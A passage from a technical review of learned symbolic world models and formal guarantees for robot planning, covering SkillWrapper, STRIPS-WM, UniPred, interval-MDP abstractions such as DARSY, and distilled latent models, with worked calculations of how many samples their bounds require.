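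The other result concerns the long run. Suppose the robot explores for *K* episodes, the learned model comes from a fixed, finite class 𝓗 of possible models, and it agrees with all the recorded data. In its simplest form, the bound is

*P*(error > ε) ≤ |𝓗| · e^(−*K*ε)

The error is the average probability that the model is wrong about the start or end of a run, for the kinds of runs the robot makes while exploring. The right-hand side goes to zero as *K* grows, so the error converges to zero in probability. To have an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough that

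*K* ≥ (ln |𝓗| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The paper's formula for the size of 𝓗 can be used to estimate how many episodes its experiment with a Franka robot arm would need. The robot had five skills and five objects, and the system invented six predicates, each involving at most two objects. With no more than two operators per skill, the formula gives at least 3¹⁵⁰⁰ possible models. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence would then take about 16,500 episodes, or about 1,100 if all 15 steps in each episode were independent, but the robot ran only three. The paper's own cap on operators per skill is far higher than two and would make the required number astronomically large. The learned model may still be good, but the bound gives no useful information about it after three episodes.

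Even with enough episodes, the result would describe an average over exploration, but a planner may choose exactly the steps where the model is wrong.

All these results also assume that the predicates' truth values can be read from an image without uncertainty. If GPT-5 gives wrong or inconsistent answers about a scene, the robot may start from the wrong symbolic state, and the theorems do not cover that error.

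### Tests in a kitchen and on a robot arm

The simulated kitchen, Robotouille, has five skills (pick, place, cut, cook and stack), four food items, a stove and a cutting board. The developers wrote 20 easy problems that take up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones that take up to 15, and 10 impossible ones. In some of the impossible problems, for example, the robot has to reorder a stack but has nowhere to put items down in the meantime. Each learning method had five rounds of 15 steps to explore. A problem counted as solved if one of the planner's first ten plans worked, and an impossible problem counted as recognised if the planner returned no plan. The figures are percentages, averaged over repeated runs:

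| Source of the model | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without the two sequence scores | 76 | 24 | 80 |
| The simulator's own predicates, learned operators | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| Predicates invented in bulk from all images | 23 | 2 | 63 |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4 | 0 | 100 |

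The developers use the impossible problems to test soundness. Random exploration got a perfect score on them too, although its model solved almost none of the possible problems. Its operators were too incomplete to produce long plans, so the planner correctly found no plan for the impossible problems, but, as the developers write, "for the wrong reasons". The test is therefore informative only together with the share of possible problems solved. By that standard, SkillWrapper's result is meaningful, though it is based on just ten problems.

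The simulator's own eight predicates fail in a different way. The planner received their true values, so it did not have to interpret images. Although the predicates describe every state exactly, none of them expresses that nothing lies on top of an object, a condition that an operator needs. The planner therefore tried to pull items from the bottom of a stack, and found plans for more than half of the impossible problems.

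SkillWrapper sometimes had an extra predicate. In the case the developers analysed, a predicate for being on the cutting board split the recorded runs into groups so small that some conditions were true in every run of a group by chance, and these conditions became preconditions.

The paper also reports that the planner tried an average of 2.7 plans for easy problems and 6.3 for hard ones. These averages are close to ten times the share of unsolved problems (26% and 60%), which would make sense if each unsolved problem counted as ten and most solved problems needed no second attempt. The averages don't show whether the planner found ten bad plans for an unsolved problem, which would mean the model is unsound, or none at all, which would mean it is incomplete.

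The Franka arm learned in three small environments, each containing some of five objects (a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge), and then faced problems with all five. SkillWrapper solved about three quarters of the problems in the training environments and 60% in the new one, compared with 67% and 53% for the expert's operators. It recognised 67% of the impossible problems. The method that invents predicates in bulk recognised 87% of them but solved only 27% and 13% of the solvable problems. The developers explain that its operators had so many unnecessary preconditions that most actions looked impossible. With five problems of each kind and three runs, SkillWrapper and the expert's operators differ by only one or two attempts.

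### An exact fit without any words

A learned model can also fit its data perfectly without using language. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) starts from a list of transitions, each containing an image, an action's ID number, and the image that followed. A neural network compresses each image into a short code. Images with the same code become one node in a graph, and each recorded action becomes an arrow between nodes. A constraint solver then gives each node a list of true-or-false bits and writes an operator for each action, so that the operators reproduce the arrows. Finally, a classifier learns to read the bits from new images.

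The recorded actions all succeeded, so they don't directly show when an action is impossible. Ajith and Chamzas assume an action is impossible at a node if it was never recorded there, but let the solver make exceptions with a penalty. When they removed this assumption, the solver still reproduced every recorded transition in a simulated table-setting task. But it used only two distinct symbolic states, while the task has 101, and no plan succeeded.

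Ajith and Chamzas also prove that, when no exceptions are allowed, the solver's constraints can be met if and only if some model with the given number of bits reproduces every recorded transition and rules out every action missing from the graph. The theorem applies to the learned graph, and they state that it does not establish that the missing actions are physically impossible or that plans will work.

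Experiments that executed plans in hand-built graphs of the true states support this. All plans succeeded in a blocks task and a table-setting task with real photographs. In the simulated table-setting task, the model also reproduced every recorded transition, but the success rate fell for longer plans.

One of the 70 operators from that task reads as follows. The researchers added the action's name for readers, since the program received only a number:

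```
(:action pick_lemon_from_2
  :precondition (and (b27) (not (b10)) (not (b24)) (not (b29)))
  :effect (and (b10) (b15)))
```

A validator can use this operator but a reader can't judge it, as with the predicate renamed `p4` in the door model. The bits also need not correspond to single facts about the table. The operator for picking up the banana from place 7 sets ten bits.

A person can still audit the plan if the actions have names. In one example, the robot takes 20 actions to rearrange a few objects, moving the mug and the banana out of the way and back, although four actions would be enough. The four-action plan passes through an arrangement missing from the data. Someone who read the 20-action plan would probably notice the unnecessary moves, while a validator would only confirm that the plan is valid.

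In a physics simulation, the classifier for the bits read 99.7% of images correctly, even with disturbances, as long as the objects were in one of the 101 known arrangements. When a slip left an object between two places, the classifier's readings became unreliable and the robot could not recover. As with Anathema and the half-open door, the classifier always returns an answer and does not indicate when a scene is unfamiliar.

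### Letting the data settle what a predicate means

In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present UniPred, which uses a language model to suggest predicates but not to judge whether they hold. They argue that classifiers based only on prompts are brittle in cluttered scenes.

For each predicate it proposes, the language model also proposes an effect pattern, which assigns +1 to skills that make the predicate true, −1 to those that make it false, and 0 to the rest. For "hand empty", picking something up gets −1, putting it down gets +1, and pushing a box gets 0. A small neural network then learns to classify images so that changes in its output follow this pattern across the recorded skills. Nobody has to label the images. If the network can't fit the pattern well, the language model receives a low score and proposes another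 pattern. In a table-cleaning task, about 20 demonstrations were enough.

Wang and colleagues report that UniPred's success rates across five simulated and two real-robot domains were two to four times those of methods that rely on pretrained models alone. UniPred also learned three to four times faster than methods that use only data.

UniPred can also handle conditions like the one missing from the kitchen simulator. For example, the robot should wipe the table only when no toys are on it. Removing a toy makes this condition true only if that toy was the last one, so the condition is not a consistent effect of any operator. UniPred therefore tracks each toy separately and recomputes "no toys on the table" after every step.

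A predicate's meaning may remain ambiguous even though the training method determines how its answers change. Suppose the gripper's fingers are closed after every successful pick and open after every placement. A network that checks only whether the fingers are open then fits "hand empty" perfectly. After a failed grasp, with the fingers closed on nothing, it would wrongly classify the hand as full. If the demonstrations contain no failed grasps, this mistake does not affect the training error, and a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand the predicate.

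### Whether an English label helps an auditor

SkillWrapper calls a predicate interpretable if it is meaningful and has an informative description. This restricts the predicate's wording, but the classifier's answers may not match that wording. The scoring step doesn't guarantee a match either, since it tests whether a predicate separates successful runs from failed ones. A predicate called "holding" can pass even if GPT-5's answers depend on something else that differs between those runs.

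The developers therefore checked GPT-5's answers by hand against the images. They counted a predicate as correct in a scene only if GPT-5 answered correctly for all the objects involved. For the Franka arm, four of the six predicates were correct in every scene, but "gripper empty" and "holding" were correct in only 60%. Errors on these two predicates caused all the planning failures. The developers traced the errors to the sponge, whose color may have been too close to the background.

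The average accuracy of 86.7% understates the problem for planning, which needs the whole symbolic state to be right. The two predicates nearly always failed together, so about 40% of the scenes had a wrong description. If the robot is holding the sponge but "holding" is evaluated as false and "gripper empty" as true, a validator will accept a plan that starts by picking up the teapot, because the plan is valid under that description.

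The developers did the same check on a two-armed robot that spreads peanut butter on bread. GPT-5 read the 12 predicates with an average accuracy of 98.5%. The least accurate, whether the knife is coated, was right in 88.3% of scenes. The individual figures imply that all 12 predicates were right in between 82% and 88% of scenes. Newer models may well read such images better, but the same calculation will apply to them.

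On the Franka arm, the symbolic model with predicates written by a human expert did slightly worse than SkillWrapper's, although GPT-5 judged the predicates in both. SkillWrapper's developers suggest that a vision-language model may interpret its own phrases more reliably than a person's. The difference in performance is too small to settle this, but if they are right, the wording that is clearest to a human auditor may not work best for the robot.

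English labels make errors much easier to find. Anyone can compare "holding the sponge" with a photograph, which is how the developers discovered the problem. No one can check `b27` this way, because it has no meaning apart from the values the solver gave it.

Labels also let a reader audit the operators. The learned operator for spreading peanut butter requires the robot to hold the jar in its left gripper. Spreading doesn't physically require this, but the robot can't put the jar down once it has picked it up, so it was holding the jar every time it spread. A reader can see that the precondition would wrongly rule out spreading with a knife that someone else had coated. The kitchen's operator for cutting, as printed, is too permissive. It accepts lettuce on any station, including the stove, whereas the expert's operator requires the cutting board.

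Checking the labels against photographs shows only how well the classifier works under the conditions of the test. The developers photographed five arrangements of the Franka arm's objects from each of two camera positions. GPT-5 classified all six predicates correctly every time from the closer position. The labels and operators were the same for the farther position, but accuracy fell to 80% for "gripper empty" and "holding" and 90% for "mug full".

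## Finite abstractions with probability intervals estimated from data

None of the learned models described so far came with a useful limit on how often its plans would fail. Their developers learned the symbols first and then measured how well the plans worked. Control theorists first decide what must be true of a finite model for its results to carry over to a continuous system, and then build a model that meets that requirement. Recent methods can build such a model from samples of the system's behavior and one assumption about how smoothly the system responds.

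### Dividing the state space into cells

Suppose the low-level state is the robot's position on the floor, and once a second a controller picks one of a few inputs, such as "drive 10 cm north". An engineer divides the floor into square cells 10 cm wide. Each cell becomes one state of a *finite abstraction*, a model with finitely many states. For each cell and input, the engineer works out the region the robot could reach from any point in the cell, and adds a transition to every cell that region touches. If the robot can drift onto the stairs from the western edge of a cell but not from the eastern edge, the model allows the drift from anywhere in the cell.

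The result is an over-approximation, so a controller that works in the model also works on the real system, but failing to find one in the model doesn't show that none exists for the real system. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction complete if a controller works in the abstraction exactly when it works on the real system. The usual way to build a complete abstraction requires that two copies of the system converge over time when given the same inputs, which many systems don't do.

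### Simulation and bisimulation

A *simulation relation* makes the idea of "allowing at least everything" precise. It matches each real state with the cell that contains it. The finite model simulates the real system if, whenever *x* lies in cell *s* and the system can move from *x* to *x*′, the model can move from *s* to the cell that contains *x*′. The same argument applies from *x*′, so the model can match a real run of any length. A proof that the model is safe therefore also holds for the real system.

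The relation is a *bisimulation* if the matching also works in the other direction, so that each real state can make every move its cell can make. The floor model doesn't meet this condition, because it lets the robot drift onto the stairs from anywhere in the cell, and a real robot at the eastern edge can't make that move.

For a controlled system, each action in the model must correspond to an input on the robot, and the model must allow whatever the robot then does. If the system is also random, the definition compares probabilities. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) requires that, for every real state in a cell and every action, the real probabilities of landing in each cell be among those the model permits.

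### A game against the worst case

A *Markov decision process* is a finite model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The robot's chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where it starts in the first cell, so a single probability can't describe the transition. An *interval Markov decision process*, or interval MDP, therefore gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability.

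*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) treats such a model as a game. The policy picks an action, and an imaginary adversary picks any probabilities that respect the bounds and add up to 1. The adversary may pick different probabilities each time. A policy's guaranteed value is its chance of success against the worst adversary.

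Suppose an action leads to the goal with a probability between 0.79 and 1, to a corridor with at most 0.15, and to the stairs with at most 0.10. From the corridor, the robot still has a guaranteed chance of 0.5 of reaching the goal. The adversary gives the goal its minimum of 0.79, puts 0.10 on the stairs and has to put the remaining 0.11 on the corridor. The action is worth 0.79 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.845. A program repeats this calculation for all cells and actions until the values settle:

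*V*(*s*) ← maxₐ minₚ ∑ₛ′ *p*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′)

The width of an interval shows how uncertain a transition's probability is. The single probabilities in Anathema's operators couldn't show this because they mixed ignorance with real randomness.

### How much 1,000 samples can guarantee

Suppose an action ends in the target cell in 900 of 1,000 samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share *p̂* is likely to be from the true probability *p*. For *N* independent samples,

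*P*(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 samples and 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001), ε is about 0.062, so for an estimate of 0.9 the true probability lies between about 0.84 and 0.96. If a plan works only when ten such steps all succeed, its estimated probability of success is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, but the guaranteed lower bound is only 0.838¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

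A model contains many intervals, and its guarantee requires all of them to be right at once. The *union bound* says that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances. To be 99.9% sure of 10,000 transitions together, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷:

| Transitions covered at 99.9% confidence | Samples for each | Interval | Guarantee for ten steps |
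|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.838 to 0.962 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.808 to 0.992 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 84,000 | 0.890 to 0.910 | 0.31 |

Covering 10,000 times as many transitions makes the interval only about 50% wider, because the width depends on δ only through a logarithm. Halving the width, however, takes four times as many samples.

The tools described below use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and is usually narrower. For 900 successes in 1,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, it runs from about 0.865 to 0.929, so the lower bound on the probability that ten steps all succeed is about 0.23.

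An event that never occurs in the samples still gets an upper probability limit above zero. If the robot reached the stairs in none of 10,000 samples, the limit is about 0.17% per step when the confidence has to cover 10,000 transitions. If that limit applied at every step, the guaranteed chance of staying off the stairs would be 0.19 after 1,000 steps and would approach zero as the robot kept running.

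Intervals that start at zero also make some tasks harder to check. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that such intervals let the adversary remove a transition. For an endless task, such as repeatedly returning to the charger, the check then becomes a true game and needs stronger methods. If every possible transition has a lower bound above zero, methods for ordinary Markov decision processes are enough.

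### From sampled points to whole cells

Each sample starts at one point, but an interval has to hold for every point in the cell. Nazeri and colleagues extend the samples by assuming that the system is *Lipschitz continuous*. Two robots that start close together, receive the same input and meet the same random disturbance η must then end close together. With *f* for the system's response, there is a constant *L* such that

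|*f*(*x*, *u*, η) − *f*(*x*′, *u*, η)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *x*′|

In a one-dimensional example, a cell is 10 cm wide, the samples start at its center, and *L* = 0.8. Every other starting point in the cell is at most 5 cm from the center, so under the same disturbance it ends within 4 cm of the observed end point. A program marks a range of 4 cm on either side of each observed end point. It counts the ranges that lie entirely inside the target cell for the lower bound, and all ranges that touch the cell for the upper bound. Of the 1,000 samples above, perhaps 850 have ranges inside the cell and 940 have ranges that touch it. With Hoeffding's margin of 0.062, the interval now runs from 0.79 to 1, and the guarantee for ten steps falls to about 0.09.

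The method doesn't require *f* to be known, but someone has to supply *L* or an upper bound on it. This value can come from expert knowledge or from the worst case of a model with unknown parameters. Estimating it from data requires further assumptions about smoothness, because a finite set of samples can't rule out a sudden jump between them. If the supplied value is too small, the certificate may be false, and the output may not show the error.

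Some ordinary situations have no useful constant. For example, a robot at the top of a staircase may fall from one position but stay upright from another a millimeter away.

### Carrying the policy back

To use the finished policy, the robot measures its position, looks up the cell and applies the input listed there. If all intervals are correct, one option open to the adversary is to imitate the real system exactly. The worst adversary can do no better for the robot than this one, so the value λ computed in the model is a lower bound on the real probability of success:

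*P*(real chance of success ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − β

The outer probability is over the random draw of samples, and β is the accepted risk that the samples are misleading. Because the intervals are all correct simultaneously, the bound holds for every policy in the model, so a program can use the same data to pick the best policy without weakening the guarantee.

Nazeri and colleagues tested their 2025 method on a simulated car that had to drive through a maze to a goal, with random errors in speed and steering. They divided the area into 144 cells and drew 200 million samples. Each action in their model is "head for cell *k*", so it is rather like a skill. The program splits each cell into nine smaller squares and chooses an input for each square. Building the model took about 72 minutes and produced 827 actions and 8,199 transitions. Finding the policy took less than a second.

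Without the smaller squares, the guarantee was vacuous. The car's next position is its current position plus a displacement, so *L* is at least 1. The range around a sample is then at least as wide as the cell, so it almost never fits inside a target of the same size.

They allowed each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000 and concluded that the whole model was correct with at least 95% confidence. That calculation covers only the transitions in the finished model. The program had also used the samples to choose among 121 inputs in every small square, which favors inputs whose estimates happen to be too high. A strict union bound would cover the intervals for all the candidates, about 23 million, and by Hoeffding's formula would make the intervals about a quarter wider.

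### DARSY

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a general software tool. The user provides a Lipschitz bound, a task and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. DARSY treats the inputs themselves as actions and includes every interval it computes in the union bound. For each cell and input, it uses a small batch of samples to determine which cells are plausible successors and a separate batch to estimate their probabilities, and it counts landing anywhere else as failure.

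The developers ran 13 benchmarks on ten systems with one to four dimensions, all at 99.9% confidence. These are five of the results with ordinary interval MDPs. The sample counts are for each pair of cell and input:

| Task | Dimensions | Cells | Certified, 1,000 samples | Certified, 10,000 | Certified, 100,000 | Time to build the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with wet floor and carpet | 2 | 900 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 25 s |
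| Weak car climbing out of a valley | 2 | 250,500 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 17 min |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 2 | 40,200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 4 min |
| Vehicle reaching a goal | 3 | 127,500 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 55 min |
| Temperature control | 4 | 20,736 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 23 min |

The car in the valley has to rock back and forth to gain speed, so it needs many steps, and a little slack in each interval accumulates over them. With 1,000 samples per pair, the certificate was only 0.055, although the policy succeeded in all 1,000 test runs.

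Those test runs support a much stronger statement about that policy. If its true success rate were below 0.993, the probability of 1,000 successes in a row would be less than 0.001. So 1,000 successful fresh runs show, with 99.9% confidence, that the success rate is at least 0.993, without cells or a Lipschitz constant. But this bound covers only one finished policy and one starting state, while the abstraction gives a bound for every starting point in every cell and also produces the policy.

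The best certificate for the car took about 75 billion simulated transitions. At ten per second, a physical robot would need more than 200 years to collect them. By comparison, Anathema learned from 167 skill executions. The interval method also accepts recorded data from a real system, but in practice the samples come from a simulator. The certificate then describes the simulator and doesn't cover hazards missing from it, such as a staircase the robot could fall down.

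### Bounds on groups of cells

Interval MDPs can be too pessimistic even with unlimited data. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with known dynamics in which the state has at least a one-in-five chance of landing in one of two neighboring cells. The region the state can reach straddles the border between them, so the lower bound on each cell's probability is zero. The adversary may then give both cells a probability of zero, which is impossible in the real system.

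A bound for the two cells together rules this out. DARSY includes such bounds in its "two-layer" model, which groups neighboring cells into blocks. This model raised the certified probability from 0.000 to 0.738 in a one-dimensional temperature task and from 0.622 to 0.743 for the pendulum. Most other benchmarks gained a few percentage points or less. Some lost a little because the union bound had to cover the additional intervals.

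Gracia and Lahijanian also propose a model in which each action has a fixed probability of leading to a given group of cells, and the adversary then picks a cell from that group. They prove that, for a given division into cells, this model's guarantees are at least as tight as those from probability intervals on cells or groups.

### Growth with dimension

With κ cells along each of *n* axes, the model has κⁿ cells. A full table of lower and upper bounds for |*A*| actions contains 2κ²ⁿ|*A*| numbers, since any cell might lead to any other. For 30 cells per axis, four dimensions and nine actions, that is about 12 trillion.

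Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, shrink the table by treating each axis separately. They assume that the disturbances on different axes are independent, so the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities of landing in the right range on each axis. The program estimates only these factors, which takes 2*n*κⁿ⁺¹|*A*| numbers, or about 1.7 billion in the same example. Because there are fewer intervals, each can be allowed a larger error probability, and by Hoeffding's formula the same precision then needs about a quarter fewer samples.

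They compared the factored models with ordinary ("flat") ones at 95% confidence, using 25,000 samples per pair of cell and action. Both programs skip entries they don't need, so the savings in memory are smaller than the formulas suggest:

| Task | Dimensions | Cells | Certified, flat | Certified, factored | Memory, flat | Memory, factored | Build time, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
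| Moving mass | 2 | 2,601 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 32 MB | 11 MB | 36 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 162 MB | 35 MB | 97 s |
| Car in a valley | 2 | 250,000 | 88.8% | 90.2% | 369 MB | 140 MB | 9 min |
| Steered vehicle | 3 | 125,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 17 min |
| Robot on a plane | 4 | 810,000 | out of memory | 86.8% | 80 GB | 3.4 GB | 2 h 17 min |

The advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 1,000 samples, the certificate for the steered vehicle rose from 0.09% to 26.8%.

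The factored method requires independence, so it doesn't apply to the car in the 2025 maze, where an error in speed shifts the car's position along both axes at once.

Factoring also doesn't change the number of cells, and the program still has to collect samples in each one. Neither set of experiments went beyond four dimensions. Even with two cells per axis, Anathema's 30-dimensional state would need more than a billion cells. One way to avoid the grid is to have a neural network learn a small set of discrete codes.

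### Guarantees for all states or for most

The survey by Samari and colleagues separates guarantees that hold over the whole state space from those that may fail on a small part of it. Methods of the second kind, including the "scenario approach", draw random states and find a model or controller that meets the requirements at all of them. With confidence 1 − δ, the requirements then fail on at most a share ε of the state space, as measured by how often the sampling visits each part. For *v* adjustable parameters, it is enough to have

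*N* ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *v* + 1)

With ten parameters, ε = 1% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, about 6,800 samples are enough. The dimension of the state doesn't appear in the formula. But the 1% that the guarantee doesn't cover could be the strip of floor at the top of the stairs, and a planner might route the robot through it. Reducing ε to zero would take infinitely many samples. SkillWrapper's bound has a similar weakness, since it limits only the average error over exploration.

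Methods based on Lipschitz continuity cover every state, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the dimension. For systems without randomness, sampling on a regular grid can remove the need for a confidence level. DARSY's intervals also hold for every point in a cell, subject to the overall 99.9% confidence. The user chooses which region to divide into cells, and leaving that region counts as failure in the certificate.

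Knowing the structure of a system can reduce the amount of data needed. If the system is linear and the measurements are free of noise, a single sufficiently varied recording can determine its behavior completely. The survey recommends methods that use such knowledge when it is reliable.

### What a person can read

A cell is a box of coordinates and has no meaning for a reader unless someone labels it. In DARSY, the user defines each label, such as "goal", "unsafe", "wet" or "carpet", as a set of boxes. The tool moves the grid lines to the edges of these boxes so that each cell has a single set of labels. The task is a formula over the labels. For example, `(!unsafe) U (goal)` means that the system must stay out of unsafe regions until it reaches the goal. In the wet-floor task, a vehicle that has entered a wet region must also visit the carpet before the goal.

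An auditor can compare the labels with a floor plan and judge whether the formula describes the right task. Unlike a learned predicate, each label covers an exact set of states that a person chose. The guarantee depends on the robot measuring its state correctly, because a wrong position leads to the wrong cell and possibly the wrong input. Boxes suit floor positions much better than camera images, since no manageable set of boxes in pixel space picks out the images of a closed door.

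The policy is nearly unreadable. For the car in the valley, it is a table that assigns one of three inputs to each of 250,500 cells. It has no short sequence of named steps, such as `unlock-door`, `open-door`, where a person might notice a mistake. If nobody labeled the vase in the hallway as unsafe, the policy may drive the robot through it, and the certificate will still be correct.

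## Latent models with a measured distance from the real system

A neural network that learns which states to group together may need far fewer groups than a grid has cells. But the error this grouping introduces is not known in advance and has to be measured.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns to turn sensor readings into actions. They *distil* this policy into a *latent model*, whose states are codes of 9 to 16 bits, and a simpler policy that picks its action from the code alone. A model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a finite model, can then analyze the two together. The robot then runs the simpler policy, and the guarantees apply only to that policy.

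### Compressing a policy and its surroundings

Training produces an encoder φ, which turns a low-level state into a code; a transition function *P̄*, which gives the probability of each next code; and the distilled policy, which picks an action for the current code. On the robot, the encoder computes that code. Inside the latent model, *P̄* supplies the next code, so the policy can run without a robot.

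The 2021 method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a code and learns to reconstruct the data from it. The autoencoder trains on steps recorded while the original policy acts in the environment. Its objective penalizes poor reconstruction of the next state, the action and the reward. It also penalizes any mismatch between the next code predicted by the latent model and the code of the state that actually follows. This second penalty vanishes if every state has the same code, and training tends towards this useless solution. In a task where a cart balances a pole, one version of the training ended with only two codes in use. Delgrange and colleagues avoided this by replaying steps with rare codes more often and phasing in the second penalty slowly.

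In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) switched to a Wasserstein autoencoder. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability around. The new training objective includes the transition error that appears in their guarantee, whereas the earlier method minimized a stand-in for it. Another term makes the distilled policy visit the same situations in the latent model as the original policy does in the real system. Distillation became up to ten times faster, and the special measures against collapse were no longer necessary.

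The newer method also predicts codes more accurately. The earlier one treated the bits of the next code as independent. Suppose an action leads either to the goal or to an unsafe state, each with probability 1/2, and one bit stands for "goal" and another for "unsafe". With independent bits, the best model gives a probability of 1/4 to both bits being set and 1/4 to neither being set, though these outcomes never occur. The 2023 networks predict each bit from the bits before it, which removes this error.

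The designer gives some bits a meaning by defining labels, such as "leg touches the ground", as tests on the low-level state. The encoder copies the labels' values into reserved bits. In a spacecraft-landing task, seven of the 14 bits are labels of this kind, including one that marks the end of an episode. The other seven have no names. The 2021 decoder can turn a code back into typical values of the original variables, which an auditor can inspect much like the pictures of Anathema's symbols. Because the encoder copies the labels exactly, the guarantee has no term for errors in the labels themselves.

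### Computing the probability of success

With the policy fixed, the latent model has no choices left, only probabilities. To find the chance of reaching a goal without entering a danger zone, the checker gives goal codes the value 1 and danger codes the value 0. It then updates all other codes until the values settle:

*V*(*c*) ← γ ∑ *P̄*(*c*′ | *c*) *V*(*c*′)

Here *P̄*(*c*′ | *c*) is the probability of moving from code *c* to code *c*′ under the distilled policy. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes later events count for less. Suppose at each step in a corridor the robot reaches the door with probability 0.90, stays in the corridor with probability 0.08 and ends up on the stairs with probability 0.02. Without discounting, the probability of reaching the door safely is 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.968.

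The discounted value never exceeds the real probability, so it is a conservative estimate for reaching a goal but can understate a danger. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always makes the agent fall down the stairs at step 200 gets a danger value of only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, although the real probability is 1. Values approach the real probabilities as γ approaches 1, but the error bound then grows without limit.

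### The losses and the bound

Two *local losses* measure how far the latent model is from the real system. The reward loss is the average error in the predicted reward, and the transition loss is the average error in the predicted distribution over next codes:

*L*ᵣ = E |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R̄*(φ(*s*), *a*)|

*L*ₚ = E *d*(φ*P*(· | *s*, *a*), *P̄*(· | φ(*s*), *a*))

In the second formula, φ*P* is the real distribution over next states after the encoder turns them into codes. The distance *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of codes. If the robot reaches the door 90% of the time and stays in the corridor 10% of the time, and the model predicts 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur while the distilled policy controls the real system.

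For the discounted probability of an event, such as reaching the goal, Delgrange and colleagues proved that

average |*V*(*s*) − *V̄*(φ(*s*))| ≤ γ*L*ₚ / (1 − γ)

where *V* is the value in the real system and *V̄* the value in the latent model. A rough argument shows where this comes from. At each step, the model and the system part ways with a probability of at most *L*ₚ on average, and after that their values can differ by up to 1. Discounting the risk at each future step gives γ*L*ₚ + γ²*L*ₚ + …, which adds up to the right-hand side.

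For total discounted reward, the bound is (*L*ᵣ + γ*KL*ₚ) / (1 − γ), where the constant *K* limits how much the model's values can vary. With rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 and γ = 0.99, *K* is at most 50.

Since probabilities can't differ by more than 1, a bound of 1 or more says nothing. The 2023 experiments reached a transition loss of 0.131 at best. For different discount factors, the formula gives:

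| γ | Weight of an event at step 100 | Bound for a loss of 0.131 | Largest loss that gives a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 1.2 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 13 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 131 | 0.0001 |

The bound is informative for this model only if nearly everything that matters happens within a few steps. The 2021 paper describes its measured transition losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, as upper bounds on the difference in value. For events, this follows from its formula only when γ is at most 0.5.

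A latent model with a large transition loss can still predict values accurately. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor in steps of 2 cm, and the encoder groups its positions into cells 10 cm long. From four of the five positions in a cell the robot stays in the cell, and from the fifth it leaves. The best latent model assigns probability 0.8 to staying, which is off by 0.2 at four positions and by 0.8 at the fifth. The transition loss is the average of these errors, 0.32, and the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 32. Yet for a goal ten cells away, the real discounted value is 0.605 and the model's is 0.611.

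### Estimating the losses from samples

Calculating *L*ₚ exactly would require the real transition probabilities, which nobody knows. Estimating it directly would mean returning to the same state many times to see what follows. Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate something at least as large from an ordinary run of the distilled policy. After each step, they note the probability the latent model had given to the code that actually came next, and subtract it from 1:

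*L̂*ₚ = (1/*T*) ∑ₜ [1 − *P̄*(φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) | φ(*s*ₜ), *a*ₜ)]

By Hoeffding's inequality, both this estimate and a similar one for the reward loss are within ε of their targets with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

*T* ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which takes about 33,400 steps. (Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form requires independent samples. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so a strict application would use steps from separate runs.)

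The bound also multiplies the margin ε. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 adds 0.99 to the bound, so even a model with an estimated loss of zero would get almost no guarantee. Reducing that term to 0.05 takes about 13 million steps, or a little over two weeks at ten steps per second. This is far more practical than the two centuries of robot time that the best interval certificate for the car in the valley needs.

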